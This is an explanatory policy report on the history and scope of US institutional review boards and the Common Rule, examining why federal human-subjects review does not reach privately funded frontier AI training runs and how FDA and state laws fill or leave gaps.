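# Why US Institutional Review Boards Do Not Cover Industry AI Development, and What That Means for Reviewing Frontier Training Runs

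## What is an institutional review board, and why did the United States create the system?

An institutional review board (IRB) is a committee that reviews research on people before it begins. In the United States, most such research needs an IRB's approval if a federal agency conducts or funds it. The board can require changes to a study or reject it. Universities and hospitals run many IRBs, and independent firms run others for a fee. All of them apply the Common Rule, a policy that federal agencies share and that the Department of Health and Human Services has codified at 45 CFR 46, subpart A.

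A university team that wants to use a National Institutes of Health grant to survey fifteen-year-olds about drug use cannot hand out its questionnaire until an institutional review board (IRB) has reviewed the plan. A company that spends its own money on a frontier training run, the large computation that produces one of the most capable AI models, usually needs no approval from any such board. The history of IRBs helps explain the difference. Officials set up the boards in response to cases that nearly all involved doctors and the particular people they experimented on, rather than to risky research in general.

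### How a board reviews a study

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021) requires a board to have at least five members with varied backgrounds. They must include at least one person who works mainly in a scientific field, at least one who works mainly outside science, and at least one who has no affiliation with the institution, personally or through immediate family. A member with a conflicting interest in a project may give the board information about it but may not otherwise take part in the review. The board can invite specialists to advise it, but they cannot vote.

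A researcher sends the board a written plan, usually called a protocol, and the consent form for participants. The protocol explains whom the team will recruit, what participants will go through, what could go wrong and how the team will protect their data. The type of review depends mostly on the risk to participants.

Research is exempt from most of the Common Rule if it falls into one of eight listed low-risk categories. These include ordinary classroom research, taste tests of wholesome food and many surveys of adults, such as those that record answers without revealing who gave them. They also include brief, harmless experiments on adults who have agreed in advance; one of the regulation's examples is playing an online game. IFP, a think tank that has studied the boards, calls this route an administrative check. Some exempt studies still need a limited review, in which a board member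 confirms that the privacy arrangements are adequate. Surveys of children do not qualify for the exemption, so the drug-use questionnaire has to go to a board.

Research qualifies for expedited review if it poses no more than minimal risk and appears on a list that the health secretary publishes. Risk is minimal when the anticipated harm or discomfort is no more likely or severe than what people ordinarily encounter in daily life or routine examinations. Cheek swabs and voice recordings are typical examples. The board's chair, or one or more experienced members whom the chair picks, can approve such a study without a meeting, but only the full board can reject it.

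Everything else goes to the full board. A majority of the members must attend, including at least one non-scientist, and a majority of those present must vote in favour.

To approve a study, the board must find that the investigators have kept the risks to participants as low as sound design allows. It must also find the remaining risks reasonable, given the likely benefits to participants and the importance of the knowledge the study may produce. The selection of participants must be fair, and the board checks the arrangements for consent, for privacy and, where appropriate, for monitoring safety as data come in. These criteria all concern the people in the study. When weighing risks, the board "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research".

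To obtain informed consent, an investigator must tell prospective participants that the study is research, what it is for, how long it will take, and what risks they can reasonably expect. The investigator must also tell them that they can refuse, or leave later, without penalty. A consent form may not ask them to sign away legal rights. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026), a board can waive consent if the study poses minimal risk, the waiver will not harm participants' rights or welfare, and the research would be impracticable without the waiver.

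The board's authority continues after approval. It reviews riskier studies again at least once a year, but normally not expedited studies or those with only data analysis left. Researchers must get the board's approval before changing a study, unless the change is needed to remove an immediate hazard. The board may send an observer to watch the research or the consent process. If investigators ignore its conditions, or if participants suffer unexpected serious harm, it can suspend or terminate approval, and must then report its reasons to the institution and the federal agency. A university's leaders can block a study that the board has approved, but they cannot approve one that it has refused.

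### The scandals and the rules that followed

In 1946 and 1947 an American military tribunal at Nuremberg tried German doctors who had experimented on concentration camp prisoners. The verdict included the Nuremberg Code, a list of conditions for permissible experiments that begins with voluntary consent. The Code became a model for later statements of research ethics but had little direct effect on American funding rules. *The Public Health Service Governing Research Involving Human Subjects* (Frankel, 1972) reconstructs the history from documents and interviews with the officials involved. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the research arm of the Public Health Service, considered adopting the Code or something like it in the late 1950s, but officials gave up because they could not devise one code that suited the whole range of biomedical experiments.

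Before 1950, no US federal or state statute specifically regulated experiments on people, and judges in malpractice cases tended to treat experimentation as a careless departure from accepted methods. In 1935, however, a Michigan court accepted that medicine could not progress without some experimentation, but said the patient had to know about it and agree.

An early forerunner of the IRB appeared in 1953, when NIH opened its own research hospital, the Clinical Center. Its officials sent every study on healthy volunteers to a committee. Studies on patients had less protection and went to the committee only if someone referred them as unusually hazardous or as a departure from accepted practice, because officials did not want to intrude on the relationship between doctor and patient. The universities that NIH funded had no comparable requirement. In 1962, researchers at Boston University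 surveyed 86 departments of medicine. Of the 52 that replied, nine had a procedural document for clinical research, and only two of those documents applied to clinical research in general. Sixteen departments used special consent forms.

Two incidents particularly worried James Shannon, the director of NIH. In one, a surgeon at a university hospital transplanted an animal kidney into a patient without consulting anyone at the institution. Shannon thought the operation could neither have helped the patient nor produced new scientific information. In the other, in 1963, cancer researcher Chester Southam and Emanuel Mandel, the director of medicine at the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital in Brooklyn, injected cancer cells into patients there. They told the patients to expect something experimental but did not tell them about the cancer cells. New York's licensing authorities found both men guilty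 of fraud or deceit and unprofessional conduct, and put them on probation.

The Public Health Service had paid for part of the Brooklyn study. When a lawsuit followed, the hospital demanded that the Service take over its defence, and the Service refused. At a meeting of the Service's advisory council in September 1965, one participant warned that it would "look pretty bad" in court, because the Service had no procedure for noticing such problems in the work it funded. Shannon told the same meeting that he was less concerned with keeping the government out of trouble than with getting institutions to take responsibility for reviewing research, without rules so rigid that they would paralyse it. The council agreed that a national code would be a mistake. Dael Wolfle, one of its members, later explained that a code would have been either too vague to apply without interpretation or too specific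 to fit the variety of research. The council therefore settled on local committees, which could judge each study on its facts.

William Stewart, the Surgeon General, turned the council's recommendation into policy on 8 February 1966. *Surgeon General's Directives on Human Experimentation* (Stewart, 1966) states that the Service would award no grant for clinical research on human beings unless the applicant explained how a committee of the investigator's colleagues would review the work beforehand. The committee had to consider the participants' rights and welfare, the methods of obtaining consent, and the risks and potential medical benefits. In July Stewart extended the policy to all the Service's grants and awards. He also replaced separate promises for each project with a single assurance from the institution, a forerunner of today's federalwide assurance. A clarification in December confirmed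 that the policy covered the behavioural and social sciences, where surveys might not endanger anyone physically but still raised questions of voluntary participation and confidentiality.

Henry Beecher, a Harvard anaesthetist, published his article "Ethics and Clinical Research" in June of that year. He described 22 ethically troubling experiments, many on patients who had never received a satisfactory explanation of the risk. One was the Brooklyn study. Another took place at the Willowbrook State School on Staten Island, an overcrowded institution for children with intellectual disabilities. From 1956 onwards, Saul Krugman and colleagues had deliberately infected newly admitted children there with hepatitis. Krugman argued that most of the children would have caught the disease at the school anyway, and parents had signed consent forms. Critics replied that the forms were misleading and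 that parents desperate for a place could hardly refuse, because for a time only the research unit was admitting children.

The first federal review policy preceded Beecher's article by four months, so the article could not have caused it. Beecher may have influenced the policy earlier through his 1959 book on human experimentation, which raised the same questions for the medical profession. Frankel concluded that the Service had strong momentum of its own. The officials he interviewed had some reason to remember themselves as ahead of events, but the dates of the policy and the article don't depend on their memories.

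In the best-known scandal, the Public Health Service's own doctors began following about 600 Black men around Tuskegee, Alabama, in 1932. Roughly 400 of the men had syphilis, and the doctors wanted to observe the disease untreated. They misled the men about what they were doing and withheld penicillin long after it had become the standard treatment. The 1966 policy did not stop the study because it attached conditions to grants, and the Service ran this study itself. The study ended only after Associated Press reporter Jean Heller exposed it in July 1972.

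Two years later Congress passed the National Research Act, which the president signed on 12 July 1974. The Act wrote board review into law, tied it to federal funding, and created a national commission to identify the ethical principles behind research on people. The health department, then called the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, already had a policy of making no grant or contract for an activity involving human subjects until an institutional committee had approved the application. It had also issued formal regulations on 30 May 1974, six weeks before the Act. IFP dates IRBs to 1974, which is fair as a matter of law, but committees had by then been reviewing grant-funded studies for eight years.

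The commission deliberated for nearly four years, including a four-day session at the Belmont Conference Center in February 1976. Its Belmont Report (HHS, *Read the Belmont Report*) came out on 18 April 1979 and rests on three principles. Respect for persons means treating people as capable of making their own decisions and protecting those less able to, and the requirement for informed consent follows from it. Beneficence means doing no harm and maximising the balance of benefit over harm, which requires assessing risks and benefits. Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who gains from it, so it governs how participants are selected. The commissioners' American example of injustice was Tuskegee, where researchers used disadvantaged rural Black men to study a disease that affects every group.

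The commissioners also defined research as activity designed to test a hypothesis and contribute to generalizable knowledge, and distinguished it from medical practice, which aims only to help a particular patient. In a footnote, they declined to set policy on "social experimentation" because they thought its problems might differ substantially from those of biomedical and behavioral research, and they left the subject to a successor body.

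The health department rewrote its regulations on 26 January 1981. The National Academies' *Tracing Changes in Regulatory Language* compares the successive versions. The 1981 version added definitions of research and of a human subject, exemptions, and an expedited review route, none of which the 1974 regulations had contained. It defined a human subject, roughly, as a living individual from whom an investigator obtains data directly or whose identifiable private information the investigator obtains. It also added the instruction to disregard long-range effects, which officials had proposed in a broader form in 1979.

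These rules belonged to one department until 18 June 1991, when 15 other federal departments and agencies adopted the same core text, known as the Common Rule (AmeriCorps, 2022). It changed little until 19 January 2017, when the agencies published a major revision with a general compliance date of 21 January 2019. By then, according to the Congressional Research Service, much health research consisted of analysing stored data and tissue samples, with no direct contact between researcher and participant. The revision let people give broad consent to future research on their identifiable data or samples. It also required consent forms to begin with the information most likely to help someone decide. The revision kept the basic structure, and the eCFR's *Basic HHS Policy for Protection of Human Research Subjects* still listed the same sections on membership, approval and suspension in June 2026.

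Much of this structure can be traced to the three cases. The Brooklyn patients did not know what was in the syringe, and investigators must now describe their procedures and the foreseeable risks. Southam and Mandel judged their own study, whereas a board now excludes anyone with a conflicting interest. The children at Willowbrook and the men at Tuskegee were easy to recruit and poorly placed to object, and boards must now ask why a study needs the people it proposes to use. In all three cases, the investigators studied particular people whom they could, in principle, have listed by name. All three also involved public money, including the Armed Forces Epidemiological Board's support for the Willowbrook work. None of the three became a scandal because of harm to people outside the study, and the approval criteria barely address such harm.

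### The stages of a frontier training run

Training a frontier model starts with pretraining. Engineers assemble a huge collection of text, code and often images, much of it from the public web, and have a neural network predict missing or upcoming pieces. After each batch of predictions, a program slightly adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that later predictions improve. This can occupy many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. People wrote most of the material, but hardly any of them have any contact with the developer. A reviewer working before training would have to rely on plans and the record of earlier models, because the new model does not exist yet.

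A freshly pretrained model continues text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers correct this in post-training, first by training the model on examples of good answers and then by using reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a high score. The scores come from paid human raters, AI models, and automatic checks such as whether a piece of code runs. Post-training also shapes how the model responds to dangerous requests.

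Testing overlaps with both phases. The developer's staff, sometimes with outside evaluators, measure what the model can do, look for dangerous abilities such as breaking into computer systems, and try to get around its safeguards. Most of these tests need no human participants. A few resemble conventional experiments, for instance when volunteers attempt a task with or without the model's help and researchers compare the results.

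A developer's employees often use a model to write software or run further AI experiments well before the public can use it. The developer may then release it as an app, as a paid service that other companies' software can connect to, or as weights that anyone can download. The developer can alter or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall weights that others have copied.

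## Why does federal review follow federal money?

Federal law ties ethics review to applications for federal money. Under section 491 of the Public Health Service Act (42 U.S.C. 289), the health secretary must require any organisation applying for the department's support for research on people to give assurances that it has an IRB to review the work. A company that never applies does not have to give this assurance. Investors and customers pay for most frontier training runs, so the requirement would rarely apply to those runs even if they all counted as experiments on people.

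### Which research the Common Rule covers

The regulation that carries out the statute, 45 CFR 46.101(a), covers research on people if a federal agency that has adopted the Common Rule conducts, supports or otherwise regulates the research.

An agency conducts research when its own staff do the work, so a new Tuskegee study by Public Health Service doctors would need a board's approval today. Support usually means a grant, a contract or a cooperative agreement, but the Defense Department's instruction on human research also includes equipment, facilities and access to the department's personnel.

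The 1991 text of the Common Rule counted research as something an agency "otherwise regulates" only if the agency was specifically responsible for regulating it as research, as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is for trials of new drugs. Wage-and-hour law did not count, because the Department of Labor applies it to laboratories and restaurants alike. The current text keeps the phrase but omits this explanation. If the old reasoning still holds, a developer's studies do not come under the Common Rule merely because some agency regulates its products or data centres.

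The health department's Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) enforces the rule for research that the department conducts or supports. OHRP's *Assurance Process FAQs* lists the departments of Defense, Energy and Commerce, the National Science Foundation and NASA among the agencies that have adopted the rule. An executive order requires the Central Intelligence Agency to follow the health department's regulations. Each agency handles its own research. For example, if a complaint concerns only a study that the Defense Department paid for, OHRP passes it to that department and joins the investigation only if the department asks for help.

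The head of each agency also makes the final decision on whether a particular activity falls under the rule. Since the 2017 revision, that decision has had to be consistent with the principles of the Belmont Report, as HHS explained in the preamble to the revised rule.

### What an institution promises

The institution, not the IRB, makes its promise to the government by filing a short form called the federalwide assurance. It needs one if it is "engaged" in non-exempt human-subjects research that the health department conducts or supports. In general, an institution is engaged when its employees or agents collect data by interacting with participants, obtain identifiable private information for research, or obtain participants' consent. It is also engaged if it receives the award directly from the health department, even when another institution's staff do all the work with participants.

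A president, chief executive or someone of similar rank normally signs the assurance. OHRP wants a person with enough authority to take administrative or legal action if a study goes wrong, and recommends that this person not sit on the IRB. The signatory promises that the institution will follow the terms of the assurance in all the research it covers, and will rely only on IRBs registered with OHRP. A small company can use an outside board under a written agreement instead of creating its own. The assurance lasts five years. It is "federalwide" because other agencies can rely on it for the research they fund, although they may ask for a separate one.

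On 27 February 2025, 12,533 assurances were active, according to OHRP's *Federalwide Assurance (FWA) Form Supporting Statement*, which the office wrote to justify a new version of the form. OHRP expected the new version to take about 20 minutes to complete, down from 30. The form is quick because an applicant only has to identify itself and make a commitment. OHRP says that approving an assurance does not mean it has found the institution to be following the rules.

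The checking comes later, and much of it depends on the institution's own reports. An institution must tell OHRP about unanticipated problems that put participants or others at risk, serious or continuing breaches, and any study whose approval its IRB has suspended or terminated. OHRP can then investigate, require corrections, and restrict or suspend the assurance, but it cannot fine anyone under the Common Rule. The agency that pays for the research can halt or end its support, and can count the episode against the institution when it next applies for funding. Since the 2017 revision, agencies have also been able to act directly against an outside IRB instead of the institution that relied on it.

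Suspension can still be a serious penalty for a university with hundreds of federal grants. In July 2001, OHRP suspended the assurance of Johns Hopkins University after Ellen Roche, a healthy 24-year-old volunteer, died in an NIH-funded asthma study. Nearly all the university's federally funded research on people stopped, though OHRP let it resume within days under conditions. Suspension would matter less to a company with one small federal study, because it could give up the study and continue all its other work.

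### One grant does not cover a whole institution

A single federal grant does not bring all of an institution's research under the Common Rule, though many people at universities believe it does. Under OHRP's current form, *FWA Form to 2029*, the assurance applies when the institution engages in research on people that an agency that has adopted the rule conducts or supports. If a university runs both an NIH trial and a survey paid for by a private foundation, the rule covers the trial but not the survey. HHS also tells prospective volunteers that some research paid for by companies, charities or wealthy individuals falls outside the rule.

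The mistake is understandable because Section 491 describes a board that reviews research "conducted at or supported by such entity", which could easily mean all the research at an institution that applies for money. In 1979 the health department proposed requiring review of all that research. Many researchers and institutions objected, and the department's lawyers found no clear mandate in the 1974 Act for reviewing research that the Public Health Service did not fund. The 1981 regulations therefore covered only funded research. They still required each institution to state the ethical principles it would follow in all its research, whoever funded it, but the 2017 revision removed that requirement.

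For many years, a US institution could also tick a box on the old form to apply the Common Rule to all its non-exempt research on people, regardless of funding source. Crystal Kelly, a compliance analyst at OHRP, described the effects in a 2024 article for research administrators, *The Implications of "checking the box" on Your Federalwide Assurance*. Ticking the box gave OHRP authority to investigate studies that had received no federal money, and required the institution to report problems in those studies just as it did for federally funded ones. Kelly wrote that this often surprised institutions. Some had evidently thought the box was just a statement of good intentions, so they failed to report incidents promptly.

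Kelly gives no figure for how many institutions had ticked the box. Even a reliable count would show only how many had accepted federal enforcement for their private research, not how much of that research IRBs were reviewing. An institution could leave the box blank and still send every study to its board under its own policy.

Officials announced in 2017 that they would remove the box, which had never been part of the regulations, but OHRP's *July Newsletter* (2025) still listed the removal as a planned change. OHRP told the Office of Management and Budget that it had delayed so that institutions could coordinate with state legislatures, because some state laws interact with the box. One commenter gave Virginia's as an example. The current form, approved through 28 February 2029, has no box, although OHRP's FAQs still describe the option.

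Institutions can still apply the Common Rule to private studies under their own policies, and HHS says that many do, but OHRP will not oversee those studies. The change has a small effect on AI companies. A developer could once submit its privately funded user studies to federal oversight by filing an assurance and ticking the box. It can still hire a board to review them, but the assurance no longer gives OHRP authority over them.

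### Why Congress made review a condition of funding

Congress considered stronger oversight before it passed the National Research Act. In 1973 a panel that the health department had appointed to investigate the Tuskegee syphilis study recommended a permanent national body to regulate at least all federally supported research on people. Senator Edward Kennedy, who chaired hearings on human experimentation that year, proposed such a body but settled for a temporary advisory commission, while the department issued its own regulations.

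That compromise explains why the United States has no national regulator of human research. It does less to explain why the law covered only federally funded research. The most likely reason is that Congress built on existing practice. The Public Health Service had required committee review and written assurances from its grantees since 1966, and Congress could turn that practice into law without creating an inspectorate or defining a new offence. The scandals that had prompted the hearings involved public money, so a rule for publicly funded research addressed them. The FDA already oversaw privately funded trials of new drugs. A condition on grants also avoided most of the constitutional questions that direct regulation of private research would have raised.

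The condition also gave officials a sanction that was easy to use. They could withhold a grantee's next payment, whereas to punish a private laboratory they would have had to prove a violation in a formal proceeding. The threat of losing funds was usually enough to secure cooperation from universities and teaching hospitals, which did much of the country's medical research and depended heavily on NIH. It would have worked poorly on a firm that did not want federal grants, but few legislators in 1974 had such firms in mind.

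### Attempts to cover private research

The most ambitious proposal came from the National Bioethics Advisory Commission, which President Clinton had set up in 1995. In 1997 it resolved that nobody in the United States should take part in research without informed consent and an independent review of the risks and benefits. In August 2001 it recommended that Congress pass a law to guarantee both protections in publicly and privately sponsored research and put a single national office in charge.

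Members of Congress drafted several such laws. Senator John Glenn introduced one in January 1997. Representatives Diana DeGette and James Greenwood backed another in 2002, and Kennedy introduced his own the same year. None became law, but any of them could have covered a company that did research on people, even if it had never received federal money.

Federal officials, who had to work within existing statutes, considered a narrower change. In July 2011 the health department and other agencies asked for comments on extending the Common Rule to all research on people at any US institution that received some funding for such research from an agency that had adopted the rule. People often mistakenly believe that grants already have this effect. Coverage would still have depended on federal money. A technology company that accepted one federal award for a user study would have brought all its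 other research on people under the rule, but it could have avoided this by declining the award.

By September 2015 the agencies had narrowed the idea to clinical trials. Their formal proposal, which HHS summarised at the time, would have covered every clinical trial at a US institution that received federal funding for non-exempt research on people, whoever paid for the trial. The Common Rule defines a clinical trial as a study that assigns people to an intervention to measure its effect on a health-related outcome. The proposal was aimed at trials that no federal rule yet covered, such as a foundation-funded comparison of two surgical techniques. It might also have covered a university's trial of a chatbot as a treatment for depression, paid for by the chatbot's maker, but it would not have covered the same company's experiments on how to keep users subscribed, because those don't measure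 a health-related outcome.

The agencies dropped even this version from the final rule in January 2017. HHS said it still wanted the standards for different kinds of research to converge, but agreed with commenters that the extension "would benefit from further deliberation". Officials postponed the question without concluding that participants in privately funded trials needed less protection, and since then they have not proposed extending the rule again.

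Several things probably helped the funding condition survive. Agencies needed authority from Congress to extend the rule to companies that received no federal support, and the 1979 episode had made officials cautious even with institutions they did fund. The gap also looked smaller than it was, because some universities voluntarily reviewed all their research and the FDA's rules covered the private research that seemed most likely to injure someone. A wider rule would also have burdened identifiable institutions with lobbyists, while most of the people it would have protected did not know they lacked protection.

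### The planned revision

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) intends to revise the Common Rule again, and its stated aims point towards less review. Its *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026* lists the revision under a heading about unnecessary administrative expenses. HHS says it is considering changes that would clarify terms, expand the exemptions for some low-risk research and make it easier to approve trivial changes to a study. It also says it wants to uphold protections for participants. None of its examples would extend the rule to privately funded work.

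APLU, an association of public universities, lists the project, *Human Research Protections: Exemptions and Clarifying Provisions Related to Institutional Review Board Oversight*, at the proposed rule stage in its summary of the 2026 regulatory agenda. At this stage, officials are working on a proposal, which they may not have finished. The White House budget office published the agenda on 3 July 2026, according to LeadingAge's *2026 Regulatory Plan and Unified Agenda Released* (2026).

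Gill (2026) reported in *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects* that the department had still not published the text of its proposal on 20 September. Gill, a critic of the administration, quotes the department's argument that protections should focus on high-risk activities. She expects the proposal to weaken safeguards against undue influence on vulnerable participants, but people outside the government cannot judge that prediction without a draft.

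A significant rule normally goes to the White House for review before publication. The government's *Executive Order Review Search Results* listed 173 pending items, the newest from 21 October 2026, and the project was not among them. After publication, the public would still have to comment and the agencies would have to decide what to keep. The previous revision took seven and a half years from the first notice in 2011 to the general compliance date in January 2019.

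In April 2026 the Congressional Research Service suggested that policymakers might consider whether the Common Rule adequately protects people whose identifiable private information is used in secondary research to develop AI applications, and whether the rule should apply to such research at all. Secondary research reuses data first collected for another purpose. The Service advises Congress but does not make recommendations, and it took no position on either question.

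### A developer with a federal contract

In the summer of 2025, the Defense Department announced agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The department adopted the Common Rule decades ago, but whether the rule covers a developer with such an agreement depends on what the department is paying the company to do.

Suppose the department hires a developer to test whether a language model helps analysts judge conflicting reports. The developer recruits 60 analysts, gives half the model, and records each analyst's accuracy over a month. If the study aims to produce generalizable knowledge, it is research. The analysts are human subjects because the developer obtains information about them by interacting with them. A brief, harmless version might be exempt if the analysts had agreed in advance, but a month is probably too long to count as brief. Without an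 exemption, the developer would need IRB approval and an assurance acceptable to the department before starting the study. If the developer broke the rules, the department could stop the payments.

A small change in purpose can take the work outside the Common Rule. If the department only wants the company to adjust a product for one office, and staff test it so that engineers can fix its faults, the work may not be research. The rule also excludes certain authorised operational activities in support of national security missions from its definition of research. Much of what a defence department buys from an AI company could fall into one of these two categories. A department that only buys subscriptions to a finished model is not supporting research.

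Now suppose that the same developer uses its own money to run the same comparison on 60,000 of its paying customers. The Common Rule does not apply. The company's assurance covers only the federal study, even if the same employees design both studies and use the same model. The company may still choose to send the customer study to the board that approved the federal one.

The developer's next training run is even further from federal review. It is privately funded, and the contract for the analyst study does not change that. The IRB reviewing the study would consider how it might affect the 60 analysts, but would have no authority over how the company trained the model they are using or over the more capable successor it is training during the study.

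If a federal agency paid for part of the training run itself, the run would meet the funding condition. But the Common Rule would apply only if the run also counted as research involving human subjects.

Under 45 CFR 46.101(d), the head of a federal agency may apply some or all of the Common Rule to research that the agency conducts, supports or regulates but that the rule would not otherwise cover. In 2015 officials proposed requiring agencies to give the public advance notice before doing so, but HHS reported in 2017 that they had dropped the idea because it could delay an agency that had decided people needed more protection. The Defense Department could therefore require extra review of AI research it funds without waiting for Congress. This power would not extend to a developer's privately funded research, which for most frontier companies includes the training runs.

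## When does US law reach privately funded research?

A drug company that pays for its own trials still needs an IRB's approval before it gives anyone the drug. The requirement comes from the law on medical products, so it applies even if the company never sought a grant. Maryland goes further and applies the federal rules to anyone who does research on people in the state. Other federal laws cover private laboratories that use certain animals or keep certain microbes.

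### Drug and device trials

The FDA adopted its own rules on research with people, 21 CFR parts 50 and 56, in 1981. As IFP explains, these rules require IRB review and informed consent for every clinical investigation of a product that the FDA regulates, whoever funds it. The share of investigational drug research that used independent IRBs rose from 25% in 2012 to 48% in 2021.

The FDA itself also reviews trials of new drugs. Federal law forbids companies to ship an unapproved drug across state lines, so a company that wants to test one must get an exemption by filing an investigational new drug application (IND). The application contains the results of laboratory and animal studies, manufacturing details, and the plan for the trial. The FDA then has 30 days to look for unreasonable risks and can put the trial on hold. If it raises no objection in that time, the company may start once an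 IRB has also approved the study.

Devices that pose a significant risk, such as heart implants, follow a similar route. The company applies to the FDA, waits up to 30 days and gets an IRB's approval. For a less risky device, the IRB's approval is normally enough.

The 30 days are a small part of the time it takes to start a trial. In 2026 the FDA set up a pilot programme to get new drugs into human testing sooner, with FDA applications due by 30 October. *FDA's Expedited IND Pilot Comes Into Focus* (Wicks, 2026) reports that the programme does not change the 30-day period. It lets companies get the agency's comments on separate parts of an application while they are preparing it, and encourages them to begin IRB review as soon as they have a draft protocol. The 30 days start only when the FDA receives the last part, according to the agency's *America Must Address Early Clinical Development*.

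The FDA can inspect trials and boards, disqualify investigators, and refuse to consider data from a study that broke the rules. Having its data refused is a serious threat to a company that has spent years on a drug and needs approval, but it means little to one that doesn't plan to sell a medical product.

If a federal agency funds a trial of an FDA-regulated product, both the FDA's rules and the Common Rule may apply. Congress told the health department to reconcile the two as far as possible, but the Congressional Research Service notes that the FDA never finalised the changes it proposed in September 2022.

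### When AI software is a medical device

Software is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, such as a program that looks for cancer in CT scans. NIH's guidance page *Research Involving Super Intelligence* (a recent executive order requires that term for AI) explains that such a program may be an investigational device if a study tests the program itself. The study must then follow the FDA's rules and go to an IRB. A researcher who only uses an existing AI tool to pull data out of medical records is not testing a device, although the study may need review for other reasons.

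In the 21st Century Cures Act, Congress excluded several kinds of software from the definition of a medical device, including billing and scheduling programs, electronic patient records, and apps that encourage a healthy lifestyle without mentioning a disease. Software that advises doctors is also excluded if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic equipment. It must work with medical information such as patient records or published studies, give its recommendations to a health professional, and let that professional independently check the reasons for them. A chatbot that advises patients directly could not use this exclusion, because its recommendations do not go to a health professional.

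A developer that sells a model as a general assistant and makes no medical claims will usually stay outside the medical device rules, even though many people ask chatbots about their symptoms. The legal test is what the maker intends the product to be used for, which regulators infer mainly from what the company claims about the product and how it designs and markets it.

Suppose the developer then trains this model further on hospital scans so that it can sell a tumour detector. According to NIH, this kind of work needs IRB review "even during the model training stage", and even if the data are de-identified. The Common Rule would not cover a study that used only de-identified data. NIH attributes the difference to the FDA's regulations, which it reads as treating data the same way as biological specimens.

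That reading is open to dispute. The FDA's device regulations define a subject to include a person on whose specimen an investigator uses an experimental device, but the definition does not mention data. NIH also wrote the page for its own researchers, and a private company's lawyers might disagree with it. If NIH is right, a board would have to review some AI training before it started. That review would cover the tumour detector's training but not the much larger run that had produced the general model months earlier.

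The device rules can also miss research that uses medical equipment for nonmedical purposes. *Ethical Oversight and Social Licensing of Portable MRI Research* examines whether marketing or sociological studies with portable brain scanners might escape federal oversight altogether. The FDA regulates the scanners as medical devices, but such a study aims to learn about consumers or communities, not to test whether the scanner works.

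### State laws on research with people

A state can regulate research within its borders even if it doesn't fund that research. This matters most for studies that neither the Common Rule nor the FDA's rules cover. *Mobile Research Applications and State Research Laws* (2021) considers one such group, health studies that independent scientists and patients run through phone apps.

Maryland has the simplest and broadest of the four state laws considered here. The Maryland Code requires anyone who does research on a human subject to follow the federal regulations, even if those regulations would not otherwise cover the research. A private company in Maryland therefore needs IRB approval before it starts a non-exempt study.

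In a letter to the governor before he signed the bill, the Maryland Attorney General (2002) explained that it would close the gap the National Bioethics Advisory Commission had described the year before. The bill would keep the federal exemptions, so a harmless survey that could skip IRB review at a university could also skip it at a company. But the company would need a reasonable process for deciding which studies were exempt, and investigators should not decide this for their own studies. Because Maryland borrows its standards from the federal government, the wider exemptions HHS is now considering could also reduce review in Maryland.

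The law took effect on 1 October 2002. It also requires boards to show their minutes, with confidential material removed, to anyone who asks. The Common Rule does not require this. A year earlier, Maryland's highest court had decided *Grimes v. Kennedy Krieger Institute*, a case about a study of lead paint in the homes of young children in Baltimore. The Maryland Attorney General highlights the court's discussion of what researchers owe their subjects and its criticism of IRBs. The lead study was federally funded, so the new law would not have filled a gap in that case.

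The other three states chose narrower laws. The Code of Virginia's *Human Research* chapter covers any systematic investigation that uses human subjects and aims at generalised knowledge, and it applies to firms as well as public bodies. An institution must set up a review committee, which must approve each study before it starts. But the chapter excludes research already subject to federal rules on human subjects, most anonymous surveys, and studies of existing, publicly available documents or data. The last exclusion would cover much of the web text that developers collect for pretraining. Virginia also exempts whatever is exempt under 45 CFR 46.101(b), although federal officials have since moved their list of exemptions to another section.

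New York also requires public and private institutions to have review committees. Under *N.Y. Public Health Law Section 2444*, a committee needs at least five members, whom the state health commissioner must approve, and it reviews each proposed project. It must consider whether the project is necessary, a question federal boards do not ask in those terms. Research on children, prisoners and people with mental disabilities needs the consent of both the committee and the commissioner.

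*N.Y. Public Health Law Section 2441* defines research much more narrowly than Maryland's law does. Its definition covers only studies that involve a physical or psychological intervention "by the researcher upon the body of the subject", and it excludes epidemiology and most work on stored tissue. An injection clearly counts, but it is less clear how a psychological intervention can be upon someone's body, or whether an experiment with a persuasive chatbot would qualify. Reading text that strangers have posted online almost certainly would not qualify. Under the section on *Applicability* (2019), the state law does not apply to studies that are subject to federal rules and comply with them. If the researchers break the federal rules, the state law applies again.

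Several leading AI developers are based in California, but the state's law on human experiments covers medical ones. Under *Health and Safety Code section 24174*, a medical experiment includes cutting a person's tissue or using a drug or device on them for reasons unrelated to their health. Withholding treatment can also count. The chapter relies mainly on informed consent and does not require committee review of every experiment. *Health and Safety Code section 24178* exempts investigators from most of the chapter if they follow the federal consent rules at an institution with a federal assurance.

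*Section 24176* (2018) lets a participant recover between $500 and $10,000 from the person in charge if that person negligently failed to obtain consent, and up to $25,000 if the failure was wilful. A wilful failure that exposes someone to a known, substantial risk of serious injury is a crime punishable by up to a year in jail, a $50,000 fine, or both.

None of these state provisions sets up an inspectorate like the FDA's. In *Human Subject Research* (2002), the Maryland Department of Legislative Services expected the state's law to have no effect on government finances, so it evidently did not expect the state to hire inspectors. Under the Maryland Code, the attorney general can ask a court to stop unlawful research, but cannot duplicate a federal investigation or sue after a federal agency has decided that no investigation is warranted. In Virginia, the institution itself may seek an injunction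 against a project that breaks the rules. That would help a university stop a disobedient professor, but a company is unlikely to go to court to stop its own project.

Few enforcement actions have been reported, and private plaintiffs brought the better-known cases. In *Daum v. SpineCare Medical Group* (1997), a California appeals court ordered a new trial for a patient who said his surgeons had not properly told him that a spinal implant was experimental. In New York, psychiatric patients and their advocates sued over a state agency's rules for research on people who could not consent. An appeals court struck down the rules in 1996, partly because the legislature had given authority over such research to the health commissioner, not the agency. In 2014, two law professors complained to Maryland's attorney general about Facebook's experiments on its users, but the complaint did not lead to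 a ruling on whether the state's statute covers technology companies.

### Animals, engineered DNA and listed pathogens

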